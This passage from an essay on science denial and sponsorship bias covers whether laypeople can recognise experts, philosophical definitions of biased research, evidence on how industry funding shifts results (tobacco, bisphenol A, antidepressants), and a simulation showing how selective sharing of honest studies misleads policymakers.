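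Oliver and these parents probably need different explanations. Gabriele Contessa (2025), in *Science Denial*, argues that the term "science denial" lumps together several phenomena, and doubts that any one of them justifies all the alarm about science denial. We can reasonably judge blame by what warning signs a person had and how much effort it would have taken to follow them up. The second town's residents had no warning, Oliver had plenty, and the third town's residents are somewhere in between.

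Some evidence suggests that vices matter. In 2021 Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin reported that two traits, indifference to the truth and insensitivity to evidence, were strongly correlated with believing misinformation about COVID-19. But a correlation doesn't show whether the traits or the surroundings came first. *Evidential Incognizance* describes a style of propaganda that floods people with unreliable information and undermines their trust in experts. On this account, people naturally respond by giving up on evidence, and so acquire a vice. If that is right, improving the surroundings might eventually improve people's thinking as well.

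*Bad social norms rather than bad believers* blames social norms. Some fail to stop people from posing as experts, or even reward them for misleading claims. Others lead people who want the truth to defer to the wrong sources. This explanation is largely compatible with Levy's account, but it suggests that a community's habits can keep its members misinformed even if nobody sets out to deceive them.

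### Whether ordinary people can recognise experts

If people can reliably tell real experts from fake ones, the third town's residents have much less excuse. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can do this. They can decide whom to believe without judging the science themselves, by asking whether a speaker has relevant expertise, is honest and answers criticism, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree.

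She uses an exchange about evolution to show how to judge whether someone answers criticism. A sceptic says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the sceptic repeats his claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't answered. If he replies that two of the animals were reptiles, he is wrong, but he has given the kind of reply that a rational discussion requires, so the listener can't fault him for failing to answer.

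Levy replies that people who want to mislead the public know these signs as well as anyone and can imitate them. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) goes through Goldman's similar list of criteria and Anderson's ranking of credentials. The table lists Anderson's signs beside the difficulties Levy raises in the book and the article.

| What to judge | Anderson's signs | Levy's objections |
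|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Training in the field, active research, influence on other researchers, major prizes | Long-running disputes have well-qualified people on both sides, and dissenters can set up their own institutions and prizes |
| Honesty | No conflicts of interest, fraud, cherry-picked data or misrepresentation of opponents | Each side accuses the other, and mainstream scientists also need grants and want prestige |
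| Answering criticism | Submits work to peer review, shares data, responds to refutations, avoids cranks | A practised debater can have an answer to everything and outshine a real expert |
| Consensus | Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts, statements by scientific academies | Dissenters say that groupthink or gatekeeping produced the agreement, and it takes expertise to check |

Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, using only Wikipedia and the first few results of a Google search. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to global warming. She also found the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed more than 31,000 signatures from people who rejected the consensus. They had distributed it with a report that imitated the format of a leading journal, including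 a fake volume number. *Scientific American* contacted a sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher among them.

So a little searching can expose a counterfeit. But Anderson didn't contact the signers herself. She trusted Wikipedia's account of what *Scientific American* had found, and a reader who considers both of them biased couldn't expose the counterfeit this way. Levy mainly argues in the 2024 article that people can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but not to decide which sources to trust first. Someone who already trusts the wrong sources may use the same criteria and end up trusting more of them.

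Levy compares laypeople who try to settle such disputes to "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgement outside their own field. If a virologist is unreliable on whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs, someone with no relevant training is unlikely to do better. But the comparison doesn't fit all of Anderson's criteria. A layperson can notice that the sceptic has ignored the whales without knowing any palaeontology. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable speakers, and his pessimism is about the disputes that remain.

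Anderson's criteria are even less help in the second town. They help guard against impostors, but they can't recover research that honest experts have never seen. The town's scientists may be highly qualified, free of conflicts of interest and willing to answer critics, and they may all agree, because they all use the pruned library. A literature review, a survey of experts and a statement from the town's academy would all support the wrong answer. Levy notes that a consensus has little value as evidence if someone has suppressed the data that conflict with it.

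### What people do with the signs

Anderson distinguishes between the ability to recognise experts and the disposition to do so, and she accepts that many Americans fall short in disposition. Her best evidence comes from experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. The researchers varied whether an author called global warming a high or a low risk, and asked whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

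When the author called the risk high, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values said yes, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. The author's credentials were the same in both cases, so participants were judging the expert partly by the expert's conclusion.

This seems to support Cassam's side, but not decisively. If a stranger with a physics degree says that the moon is hollow, it is reasonable to think less of the stranger. Participants who were already confident about the climate may have reasoned the same way, in which case the question is how they became so confident. Participants also couldn't look anything up during the experiment, so it doesn't test Anderson's claim about what a short web search can achieve.

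Other research Anderson cites suggests that people do care what scientists think. Malka and colleagues found that people who had seen "balanced" news reports, with a dissenter alongside the mainstream view, were less likely to believe in global warming. The reports seem to have worked by persuading them that scientists disagreed. How often people see such reports depends on where they live. According to one analysis, nearly 60% of articles on climate change in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. Readers in these countries were in roughly the position of the two towns.

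Better education may not make up for poor surroundings. Levy cites research in which critical thinking lessons had small, short-lived benefits. He also notes that better-educated Republicans are less likely than other Republicans to accept the consensus on climate change, perhaps because education gives people more arguments against conclusions they distrust.

### How much deference is reasonable

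Robert Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy that improving people's surroundings usually does more good than urging them to think harder. But they reject his claim that it is rational to defer to authorities without much question, simply because they are authorities.

Levy defends deference by arguing that humans owe most of their knowledge to copying what others have worked out, often without understanding it. One of his examples is a group of nineteenth-century colonial explorers who ignored indigenous people's advice about food, which would have saved their lives. Simpson and Handfield reply that these explorers constantly deferred, for instance to their own society's experts on navigation. They think the explorers' mistake was to defer only to their own side, and that Levy's account can't easily explain why this was wrong.

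They also describe a member of a doomsday cult whose leader predicted that the world would end on a particular date. When the date passes, the leader uses complicated astronomy to argue that the world will end a year later. The follower can't check the astronomy, and the leader still has all the outward signs of authority. Even so, the follower can see that the story doesn't make sense and ought to stop believing it.

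The example shows that people without expertise can sometimes recognise a false authority, which counts against Levy's more sweeping statements. But the follower has unusually clear evidence, a failed prediction that anyone could check. Levy accepts that track records are useful in such cases, and says that disputes this easy to settle tend not to last. Voters get no such clear test of a weedkiller that causes cancer after twenty years.

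Simpson and Handfield also object that improving the surroundings requires critical judgement. Levy wants universities to stop paying fees to fake journals, and wants researchers to register their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they can't quietly drop unwelcome results. But somebody has to decide which journals are fake, and that person can't simply defer to whoever looks authoritative. Simpson and Handfield think that a healthy community needs both people who mostly rely on existing knowledge and people who question it, and that the best balance depends on how many are already doing each.

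In *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment*, Levy argued that people can't reasonably take responsibility for their own health while the evidence they depend on is polluted, and that cleaning it up would probably take some kind of regulation. He compared regulation to a bump in a rug, which people can shift but can't get rid of. People who want individuals to make their own health choices may therefore have to accept more rules for the journals and institutions that inform those choices. Whoever writes the rules will need a way to tell slanted research from research that merely reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

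## What makes research biased

Anyone who wants to keep slanted research out of the weedkiller referendum needs a definition of bias that doesn't depend on whether people like the results. Roughly, research is biased when somebody's interests or preferences distort it in favour of one answer. Sponsorship bias is distortion in favour of whoever pays for the research. The main difficulty is defining "distort", which philosophers of science explain in two rival ways.

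### Error, fraud and interest

Suppose ten teams each test the weedkiller on fifty rats. By chance, one team may get unusually hardy animals and another unusually frail ones. Such errors go in both directions, and larger studies reduce them. Bias pushes results the same way each time, so a larger study with the same bias only estimates the wrong value more precisely. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, also separates bias from mistakes in reasoning. A miscalculation is a mistake in reasoning, whereas preferring some data to others is a practical choice, which interests can influence without the researcher noticing.

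Selective reporting of real data can bias research without any fraud. Reutlinger's *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?* (2020) gives the example of a year-long trial of the arthritis drug Celebrex, sponsored by the drug's manufacturer. The published results suggested that Celebrex caused fewer side effects than older drugs, but they covered only the first six months. Over the whole year, it had no advantage.

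A funder's interest in the result isn't a bias either. The US Institute of Medicine defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, and that influence may never occur. If the weedkiller is safe, its maker will want a study to show that it is, and an accurate study will. Reutlinger therefore counts a study as affected by sponsorship bias only if its outcome is systematically wrong in a way that suits the sponsor.

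### How much evidence is enough

Bias is harder to separate from a judgement about how much evidence is enough. No study makes it certain that a product is safe, so scientists have to decide when to accept that it is. If they ask for little evidence, they will approve more products that are dangerous, but if they ask for a lot, they will reject more that are safe. Which mistake is worse depends on what people value, and the data can't settle that. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

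The argument gives companies a surprisingly good defence. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association funded a study by the British epidemiologist Richard Doll of vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics. An earlier review had linked it to liver and brain cancer. Doll left brain cancers out of his mortality calculation because the link to them came only from that review and nobody had tested it independently. This sounds like ordinary scientific caution. Ohnesorge (2020) explains in *The Limits of Conventional Justification* that a company could also say it merely worries more than its critics about losing a useful material.

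Some philosophers want to keep moral, political and commercial values out of science altogether. Gregor Betz proposes that scientists state how uncertain their findings are instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets such values help to justify a hypothesis will have to accept funder bias as legitimate too. Torsten Wilholt disagrees. He thinks that values influence even excellent research, but that we can still say what is wrong with biased research.

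### Broken conventions or false claims

In Wilholt's *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), researchers are biased when they break a convention of their research community, written or unwritten, to make a preferred result more likely. Conventions matter because scientists rely on results they can't check themselves. Leefmann's example is statistical significance. If some teams called a result significant at the 5% level and others at 7% or 9%, readers wouldn't know what "significant" meant in a given paper. No level is uniquely correct, but a shared one lets researchers trust and use each other's work.

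Reutlinger objects that a convention may itself be unjustified, so breaking it can't be what makes research biased. On his account, research is biased when researchers make false claims about how far their data support a hypothesis. Their intentions don't matter, which is an advantage because intentions are hard to establish.

Reutlinger applies this to Sheldon Sommers, a scientist who worked for a research council funded by tobacco companies. Sommers testified that smoking was not a cause of lung cancer "in the scientific sense", because a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do, so by this standard no correlation could be evidence that smoking causes it. Reutlinger replies that scientists routinely accept causes that only raise the probability of an effect, and that Sommers therefore made a false claim about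 the evidence.

### Rats that could not show the harm

Bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and food cans, acts like the hormone oestrogen. Several industry-funded studies of low doses used CD-SD rats, a strain known to be insensitive to such chemicals. Two other industry-funded studies included a positive control, a group of animals given a known carcinogen to check that the test could detect harm. Those animals showed no effect either, and the published articles didn't mention that the animals had served as a control. Later industry-funded studies had no positive control at all.

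Finding no effect in an insensitive strain of rat is not evidence that a chemical is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a chemical is as likely to be safe as harmful, and that studies with ordinary rats would find an effect 90% of the time if it were harmful and 5% if it were safe. A study that finds no effect then raises the probability that the chemical is safe from 50% to about 90%. If studies with insensitive rats find an effect 5% of the time in both cases, the same finding leaves the probability at 50%. Researchers who present it as evidence of safety are making a false claim, so the study is biased on Reutlinger's account. It is also biased on Wilholt's, because toxicologists had a convention against using this strain for this purpose.

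In a 2005 survey that Reutlinger cites, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes excluded all studies that used CD-SD rats. Of the rest, 94 of 98 government-funded studies reported significant effects at low doses of bisphenol A, compared with none of the eight industry-funded ones. The choice of rat therefore can't explain the whole difference. In a later letter, *Bisphenol A* (2006), vom Saal and Hughes criticised a review funded by the American Plastics Council. The review covered only 19 of a much larger number of studies and called the evidence for low-dose effects very weak.

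Regulators had their own conventions for judging studies. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers and colleagues (2009) complained that agencies had declared bisphenol A safe mainly because of a few industry-funded studies that followed official laboratory rules. Tyl (2009), who directed some of the criticised studies, defended the role of research that follows official guidelines in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. According to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dismissed seven of eight low-dose studies for reasons such as unclear methods or too few doses.

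Each side could therefore accuse the other of breaking a convention, and Wilholt's definition doesn't settle whose conventions count. Reutlinger's account works better here because whether a particular rat could have shown the harm doesn't depend on which community's conventions apply.

### The trial nobody published

Unfavourable trials that go unpublished are a problem for both accounts. Bero (2019), in *When big companies fund academic research, the truth often comes last*, reports that research contracts often give the funder the final say on publication. Whether withholding results breaks a convention depends on the field. Ohnesorge cites an estimate that 95% of phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, remain unpublished. Their results would help researchers judge the risks of similar molecules, but withholding them is normal practice, so it doesn't count as bias on Wilholt's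 definition.

Ohnesorge calls this "structural industry bias" and argues that scientists should treat conventions as provisional. Nineteenth-century physicists at first had no good way to decide whether to base temperature scales on mercury, air or alcohol, so they picked a standard and later compared how well the substances performed. Drug researchers can assess their convention in a similar way. Publishing every phase 1 result would make harms easier to detect without making benefits harder to detect, so the present practice is worse no matter how one weighs harms against benefits.

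Reutlinger's principle is that researchers should consider all the data from a study, and perhaps from a series of studies on the same subject. The principle explains why the Celebrex research was biased. It is harder to apply when a company pays two teams to run separate trials and publishes only the trial with favourable results. The team that ran the published trial may not know about the other one, and may have reported its own results accurately.

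Sponsors can also help set the conventions. Leefmann takes an example from the philosopher Bennett Holman. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The FDA and drug companies organised a conference to decide whether trials had to measure deaths or only extra beats. Industry-friendly speakers dominated it, the chairman prevented critical discussion, and the FDA accepted the easier measure. In a later trial that did count deaths, 56 of 730 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

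Researchers who measured only extra heartbeats were following the agreed standard, and the drugs did suppress those beats. Reutlinger could say that the false claim was the inference that the drugs saved lives. Leefmann thinks this misses how companies made a disputed idea look certain, and prefers a social account like Wilholt's because it can also examine how the experts reached their consensus.

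### When every study is sound

Suppose the weedkiller's maker pays for an accurate study of how much the product raises wheat yields, only because the topic serves its interests. The researchers break no convention. Although Reutlinger leaves open whether his account covers bias in the choice of topic, it would be odd to call this study biased, because somebody has to choose what to study and farmers can use the result. But if the company pays for fifty such studies and nobody pays for one on cancer, voters will learn a lot about wheat yields without learning about the cancer risk.

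Selective publication can do more damage. Suppose the weedkiller is dangerous, and any competent study has a 70% chance of detecting this. The company commissions ten studies. Seven find harm, three miss it by chance, and the company publishes only the three that missed it. Each of those three would pass an inspection of its methods. Now suppose a reader starts out undecided, assumes that these were the only studies, and knows that a safe product would get a clean result 95% of the time. That reader should become 97% confident that the weedkiller is safe. All ten results would have left almost no doubt that it is dangerous.

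A study is biased if interests have led its researchers to overstate what their data support. Published studies as a whole can mislead careful readers even if no single study is biased, because it also matters which studies people ran and which they published.

### How much sponsorship shifts results

Reviews of research on passive smoking show one of the largest known differences in conclusions between authors with industry links and those without. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

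BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* described the industry-linked reviews as "88 times more likely" to reach this conclusion. That figure is a ratio of odds, adjusted for differences such as the articles' quality and topic. The industry-linked reviews reached the conclusion about seven times as often as the others (94% compared with 13%). The comparison can't show whether money changed the authors' minds or companies chose people who already doubted the danger, a practice known as industrial selection.

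The broadest evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covers 75 papers. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

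| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |

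A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would. The gap is much smaller than the one for passive smoking, but it appears in research that doctors use every day. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

Laboratory research can show larger gaps between company-funded and independent findings. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes an analysis of studies on whether an anaemia treatment for cancer patients might make tumours grow. Of 34 studies by researchers without company funding, 32 found that the drug could set off the relevant cell signals. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by manufacturers reported this.

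Companies may simply pay for trials of better drugs, so the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of exactly the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, extended the comparison to 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

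Oostrom found that a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage over the weakest treatment in a trial, usually a placebo, which was 0.35. She also found that companies tend to fund better drugs and compare them with weaker competitors, so simple comparisons between company-funded and other trials mix several causes. Bero worked on both the passive-smoking comparison and the Cochrane review, so it is especially useful that Oostrom reached the same general conclusion with a different method.

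### Why quality checks miss it

A standard quality check covers whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments and kept track of everyone. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies on most of these points, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. A company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to run its trials carefully.

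Such checks don't cover whether the trial's question was fair. A properly randomised trial can still compare a new drug with a weak competitor, and a careful laboratory can still test the wrong kind of rat. The checks also do little about how conclusions are worded. The article on a company-sponsored trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents called the drug "generally well tolerated", although 11 of the 93 patients taking it had serious adverse effects, compared with two on a placebo.

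Above all, nobody can inspect an unpublished study. Fugh-Berman cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials in which 32% of those with full industry funding were published within two years, compared with 54% of government-funded trials. Oostrom found that recorded trial features such as dosage, length and patients' ages explained almost none of the sponsorship effect, although her estimate was imprecise. Unpublished trials seemed to matter far more. Including them would have reduced the effect by about 50% or 90%, depending on how many she assumed were missing.

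Bero therefore wants reviewers to treat the source of funding as a risk in itself. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), she says reviewers have no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases". But a reviewer who marks down every company-funded trial will mark down many accurate ones.

### The case for company money

Much of the research would not exist without company money. Oostrom cites estimates that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. A company's study of a weedkiller is better than no study for a reader who knows roughly how far to discount it. Leefmann credits collaboration between companies and universities with the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines.

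Researchers in science policy tend to be enthusiastic about partnerships between academics and industry. *What, Me Worry?* (Holman 2021) surveys their evidence that academics who work with industry publish more and better-regarded papers and obtain more patents. In one study, the gain in productivity turned into a loss once industry was involved in more than 30–40% of a researcher's projects. Industry-funded researchers were also twice as likely to refuse requests to share data or materials.

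Holman thinks this literature can't show whether industry money makes science more reliable, because it counts publications and citations without checking whether the findings are true. A slanted trial in a famous journal would count as a success. He thinks philosophers also have only a partial view, because they concentrate on how industry corrupts research. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, conclude that commercial interests can make research either more or less reliable. This seems right, and it suggests that banning company funding would be a poor remedy.

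### What registration and disclosure repair

If unpublished trials cause much of the distortion, researchers should have to register a trial publicly before they know its result. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require this for publication. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for that difference was weaker. She warns that there were other changes in this period, including a 2007 US law that required researchers to report results. By one estimate fewer than half complied, and by 2020 the government had never fined anyone for failing to.

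In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. The US trial register opened in 2000, and researchers who registered had to name their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer look through many outcomes and present the most flattering one as the trial's purpose.

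A before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the change, since ordinary heart treatment had also improved, leaving new drugs less room to help. But these trials were publicly funded, which suggests that registration guards against researchers' own hopes as well as sponsors' interests. Registration does little to prevent unfair comparisons that researchers announce in advance, and the journals' rule applies only to trials in people, so it wouldn't have covered the bisphenol A studies in rats.

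Disclosing funding takes little effort, but it helps readers less than one might expect. Three quarters of the passive-smoking reviews didn't say who had paid for them, so their readers had no chance to be suspicious of the funder. A statement about who paid for a trial may also leave out the researchers' own financial ties. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* reports that lead researchers had financial ties to the drug industry in 132 of 195 drug trials published in 2013. Even readers who know about every payment still have to guess how much it affected the research.

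Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt people had been fairly warned, or because they expected the estimators to discount the advice. The estimators did discount it, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were worse than when they had known nothing about the payments.

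## How honest studies can be selected so that rational readers are misled

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had the largest circulation of any publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". In 1953 doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed cancers. The largest US tobacco companies responded in 1954 by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hiring C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, to run it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill convinced the companies that it would be better to support science than to shun it.

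The committee's official purpose was to support research into smoking and health. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call it a propaganda machine that mainly found, funded and promoted research contradicting the growing agreement that smoking kills. They distinguish two parts of what Oreskes and Conway named the "tobacco strategy". Selective sharing means publicising other researchers' genuine findings, but only those that favour one side. In 1954, the committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Biased production means running or funding studies and publishing only the favourable ones, as the weedkiller maker did when it commissioned ten studies and published three.

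The sugar industry had founded a body to pay for favourable research in 1943. Its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco committee in 1954 and was well placed to pass on what he had learned, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* points out. The tobacco committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until a legal settlement dissolved it in 1998. In 2006 a court banned US tobacco companies from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

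It is hard to tell from the history alone how much difference the strategy made. Smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money, so change might have been slow anyway. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer simulation in which propaganda is the only thing that can keep policymakers from learning the truth.

### A simulation without bad science

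The simulation adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman had already applied to science. In the simulation, doctors have an old treatment that works half the time. A new treatment works slightly more often, but at the start nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. A propagandist wants policymakers to keep preferring the old treatment. In the tobacco case, smoking corresponds to the old treatment and quitting to the new one.

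Each round has four steps:

1. Every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing new.
2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are in contact with, and all of them revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence.
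3. The propagandist looks through all the results, picks out those in which the new treatment did badly, and sends them to every policymaker.
4. Policymakers, who do no research themselves, use Bayes' rule on what the propagandist sent and on the results of whichever scientists they listen to.

Policymakers start out sceptical, with an average confidence of 25% that the new treatment is better. A run ends when every scientist has either given up on the new treatment or become almost certain that it is better. Weatherall and colleagues tried communities of 4 to 50 scientists and studies of 1 to 1,000 patients, with 1,000 runs for each combination. They excluded the runs in which the scientists themselves got the wrong answer.

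Without a propagandist, policymakers lagged slightly behind the scientists but reached the same conclusion. With a propagandist, many combinations of settings left the scientists almost certain of the truth and the policymakers almost certain of the opposite. Nobody in the simulation faked a result, designed a poor study or kept a study from being published.

### One round of evidence

Suppose the new treatment works with probability 0.55, the only rival hypothesis is that it works with probability 0.45, and each of 20 scientists tries it on ten patients. The average study has 5.5 successes. But about 26% of studies have four successes or fewer, so by chance they favor the wrong hypothesis. Another 23% have exactly five successes and favor neither.

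A success is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely on the true hypothesis as on its rival. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.22, and each failure divides them by 1.22. Each success cancels one failure, so only the difference between their numbers matters. (In general, if the true hypothesis is 0.5 + ε and its rival is 0.5 − ε, a study multiplies the odds on the truth by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε) to the power of successes minus failures.) A result of 4 in 10 has two more failures than successes, so it multiplies the odds on the truth by 0.67. A reader who was undecided should become 40% confident in the truth.

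Each scientist a policymaker hears directly reports an average of 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures per round, a net gain of one success. The propagandist relays every adverse study from all 20 scientists. There are about five of these per round, averaging about three more failures than successes each, for a total of 15.8 net failures. A policymaker's evidence therefore drifts towards the truth only if they hear at least 16 of the 20 scientists directly.

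This calculation, like the model, counts relayed results twice. An adverse result that a policymaker hears from both the scientist who found it and the propagandist has the same effect as two separate results. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because repetition does make evidence more persuasive. If the policymaker recognises the repeats, hearing from only nine scientists is enough for their results to outweigh the propagandist's. The nine have a lead of nine successes, and the propagandist can add only the adverse results of the other eleven, which come to 8.7 net failures.

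| Scientists heard directly, out of 20 | Average lead of successes per round, repeats counted twice | Average lead, repeats counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.8 | −15.8 |
| 5 | −10.8 | −6.9 |
| 9 | −6.8 | +0.3 |
| 15 | −0.8 | +11.0 |
| 16 | +0.2 | +12.8 |
| 20 | +4.2 | +20.0 |

Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting. The pattern was similar, but the propagandist was less effective, particularly against policymakers who heard from many scientists. The difference is large enough to matter in practice, because readers can often check whether two reports describe the same study.

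If voters take the place of policymakers, the propagandist's mailing becomes a common cause of their judgements. Each voter may hear from a few different scientists, but all receive the same adverse results in the mailing. If most voters hear from too few scientists to outweigh it, their competence on this question falls below one half, and a larger electorate is more likely than a smaller one to get it wrong.

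### When selective sharing works

The propagandist depends on scientists to produce results that point the wrong way, which are rare when the truth is obvious. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time and the rival hypothesis were that it worked 30% of the time, fewer than 5% of ten-patient studies would point the wrong way. In each round, the misleading studies from all 20 scientists would together contain, on average, only 2.4 more failures than successes, while a policymaker who heard from a single scientist would see, on average, four more successes than failures. Medical evidence is rarely this clear, because real effects are often small compared with the differences between patients. Weatherall and colleagues therefore expect studies of people to produce many misleading results that propagandists can use.

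Small studies have the same drawback. The table shows what happens when the scientists divide 200 patients per round into larger or smaller studies, with a true success rate of 0.55. Across all the results, successes outnumber failures by 20 on average, however the patients are divided.

| How scientists divide 200 patients | Studies that point the wrong way | Net failures available to the propagandist |
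|---|---|---|
| 200 studies of one patient | 45% | 90 |
| 20 studies of ten patients | 26% | 15.8 |
| Two studies of 100 patients | 13% | 1.6 |

A large study reports its failures alongside its successes, so a propagandist can't pass on one without the other. Readers who see all the evidence can add up the results, so it matters little to them whether the studies are small or large. Study size becomes so important only when someone selects which studies readers see. The pressure on scientists to publish often therefore does further harm, because it encourages many small studies instead of a few large ones.

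A larger scientific community can make policymakers worse off, because they have time to follow only so many scientists. If a policymaker hears from ten of them and the community grows from 20 to 40, the lead from those ten stays the same, while the propagandist's supply of net failures doubles to about 32.

Long debates can also help the propagandist. Zollman found that scientists sometimes do better if they share results with only a few colleagues, because a run of bad luck is then less likely to make the whole community give up on a good idea. But sparse contact also delays agreement. In the example, suppose that all 20 scientists start undecided and keep testing the new treatment, and a policymaker hears ten of them. If all the scientists share their results, two rounds typically make them more than 99.9% confident in the truth, while the policymaker's confidence drops from 25% to about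 3%. If each scientist hears only two neighbours, they need about eight rounds to pass 99%, and by then the policymaker's confidence has fallen to roughly 1 in 35,000.

The extra rounds help instead when the scientists influence the policymaker more than the propagandist does, so the simulations don't justify rushing every scientific debate. But they show that the pace that suits scientists may not suit the public when somebody filters what the public hears.

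### Paying for studies and keeping most of them private

A company that relies on biased production has to generate its own unlucky results. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the propagandist had money for research and used the same honest methods as everyone else. Its only misconduct, if it counts as misconduct, was not publishing the unwelcome studies. Propagandists with more money did more damage, and policymakers who heard from more scientists were again harder to mislead. But a larger scientific community now always helped, because the propagandist no longer used the community's results.

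The company does best to split its money into the smallest studies that will still be taken seriously. Suppose a policymaker hears from ten scientists who each test ten patients, and together their results average ten more successes than failures per round. The company can afford to test 50 patients. If it runs one study of 50, the result will usually favour the new treatment and stay private. On average, the company will have only about one net failure to publish. Five studies of ten patients would provide about four, and fifty studies of one patient would provide 22.5, which is more than enough to outweigh the ten scientists' results.

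No journal would accept fifty trials with one patient each, so a real company can't go that far. The company may also get no results it can use, or find that readers ignore the results because of who paid for them. Selective sharing avoids these problems. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that it is often more effective, especially if the scientific community is large and the effect is hard to detect. Rules against fraud, or even against hiding trials, would not prevent it.

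### Journalists who give both sides

Reporters can also filter the evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's "Fairness Doctrine" required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway describe how the tobacco industry used the doctrine to demand coverage of its side.

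In another version of the simulation, policymakers get all their information from a journalist, who reports one result in favour of each treatment every round. Weatherall and colleagues compared this with a journalist who picks two results at random and one who reports everything. Balanced reporting never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than the alternatives did, and often made them much less accurate. Policymakers who received balanced reports still moved towards the truth, but slowly.

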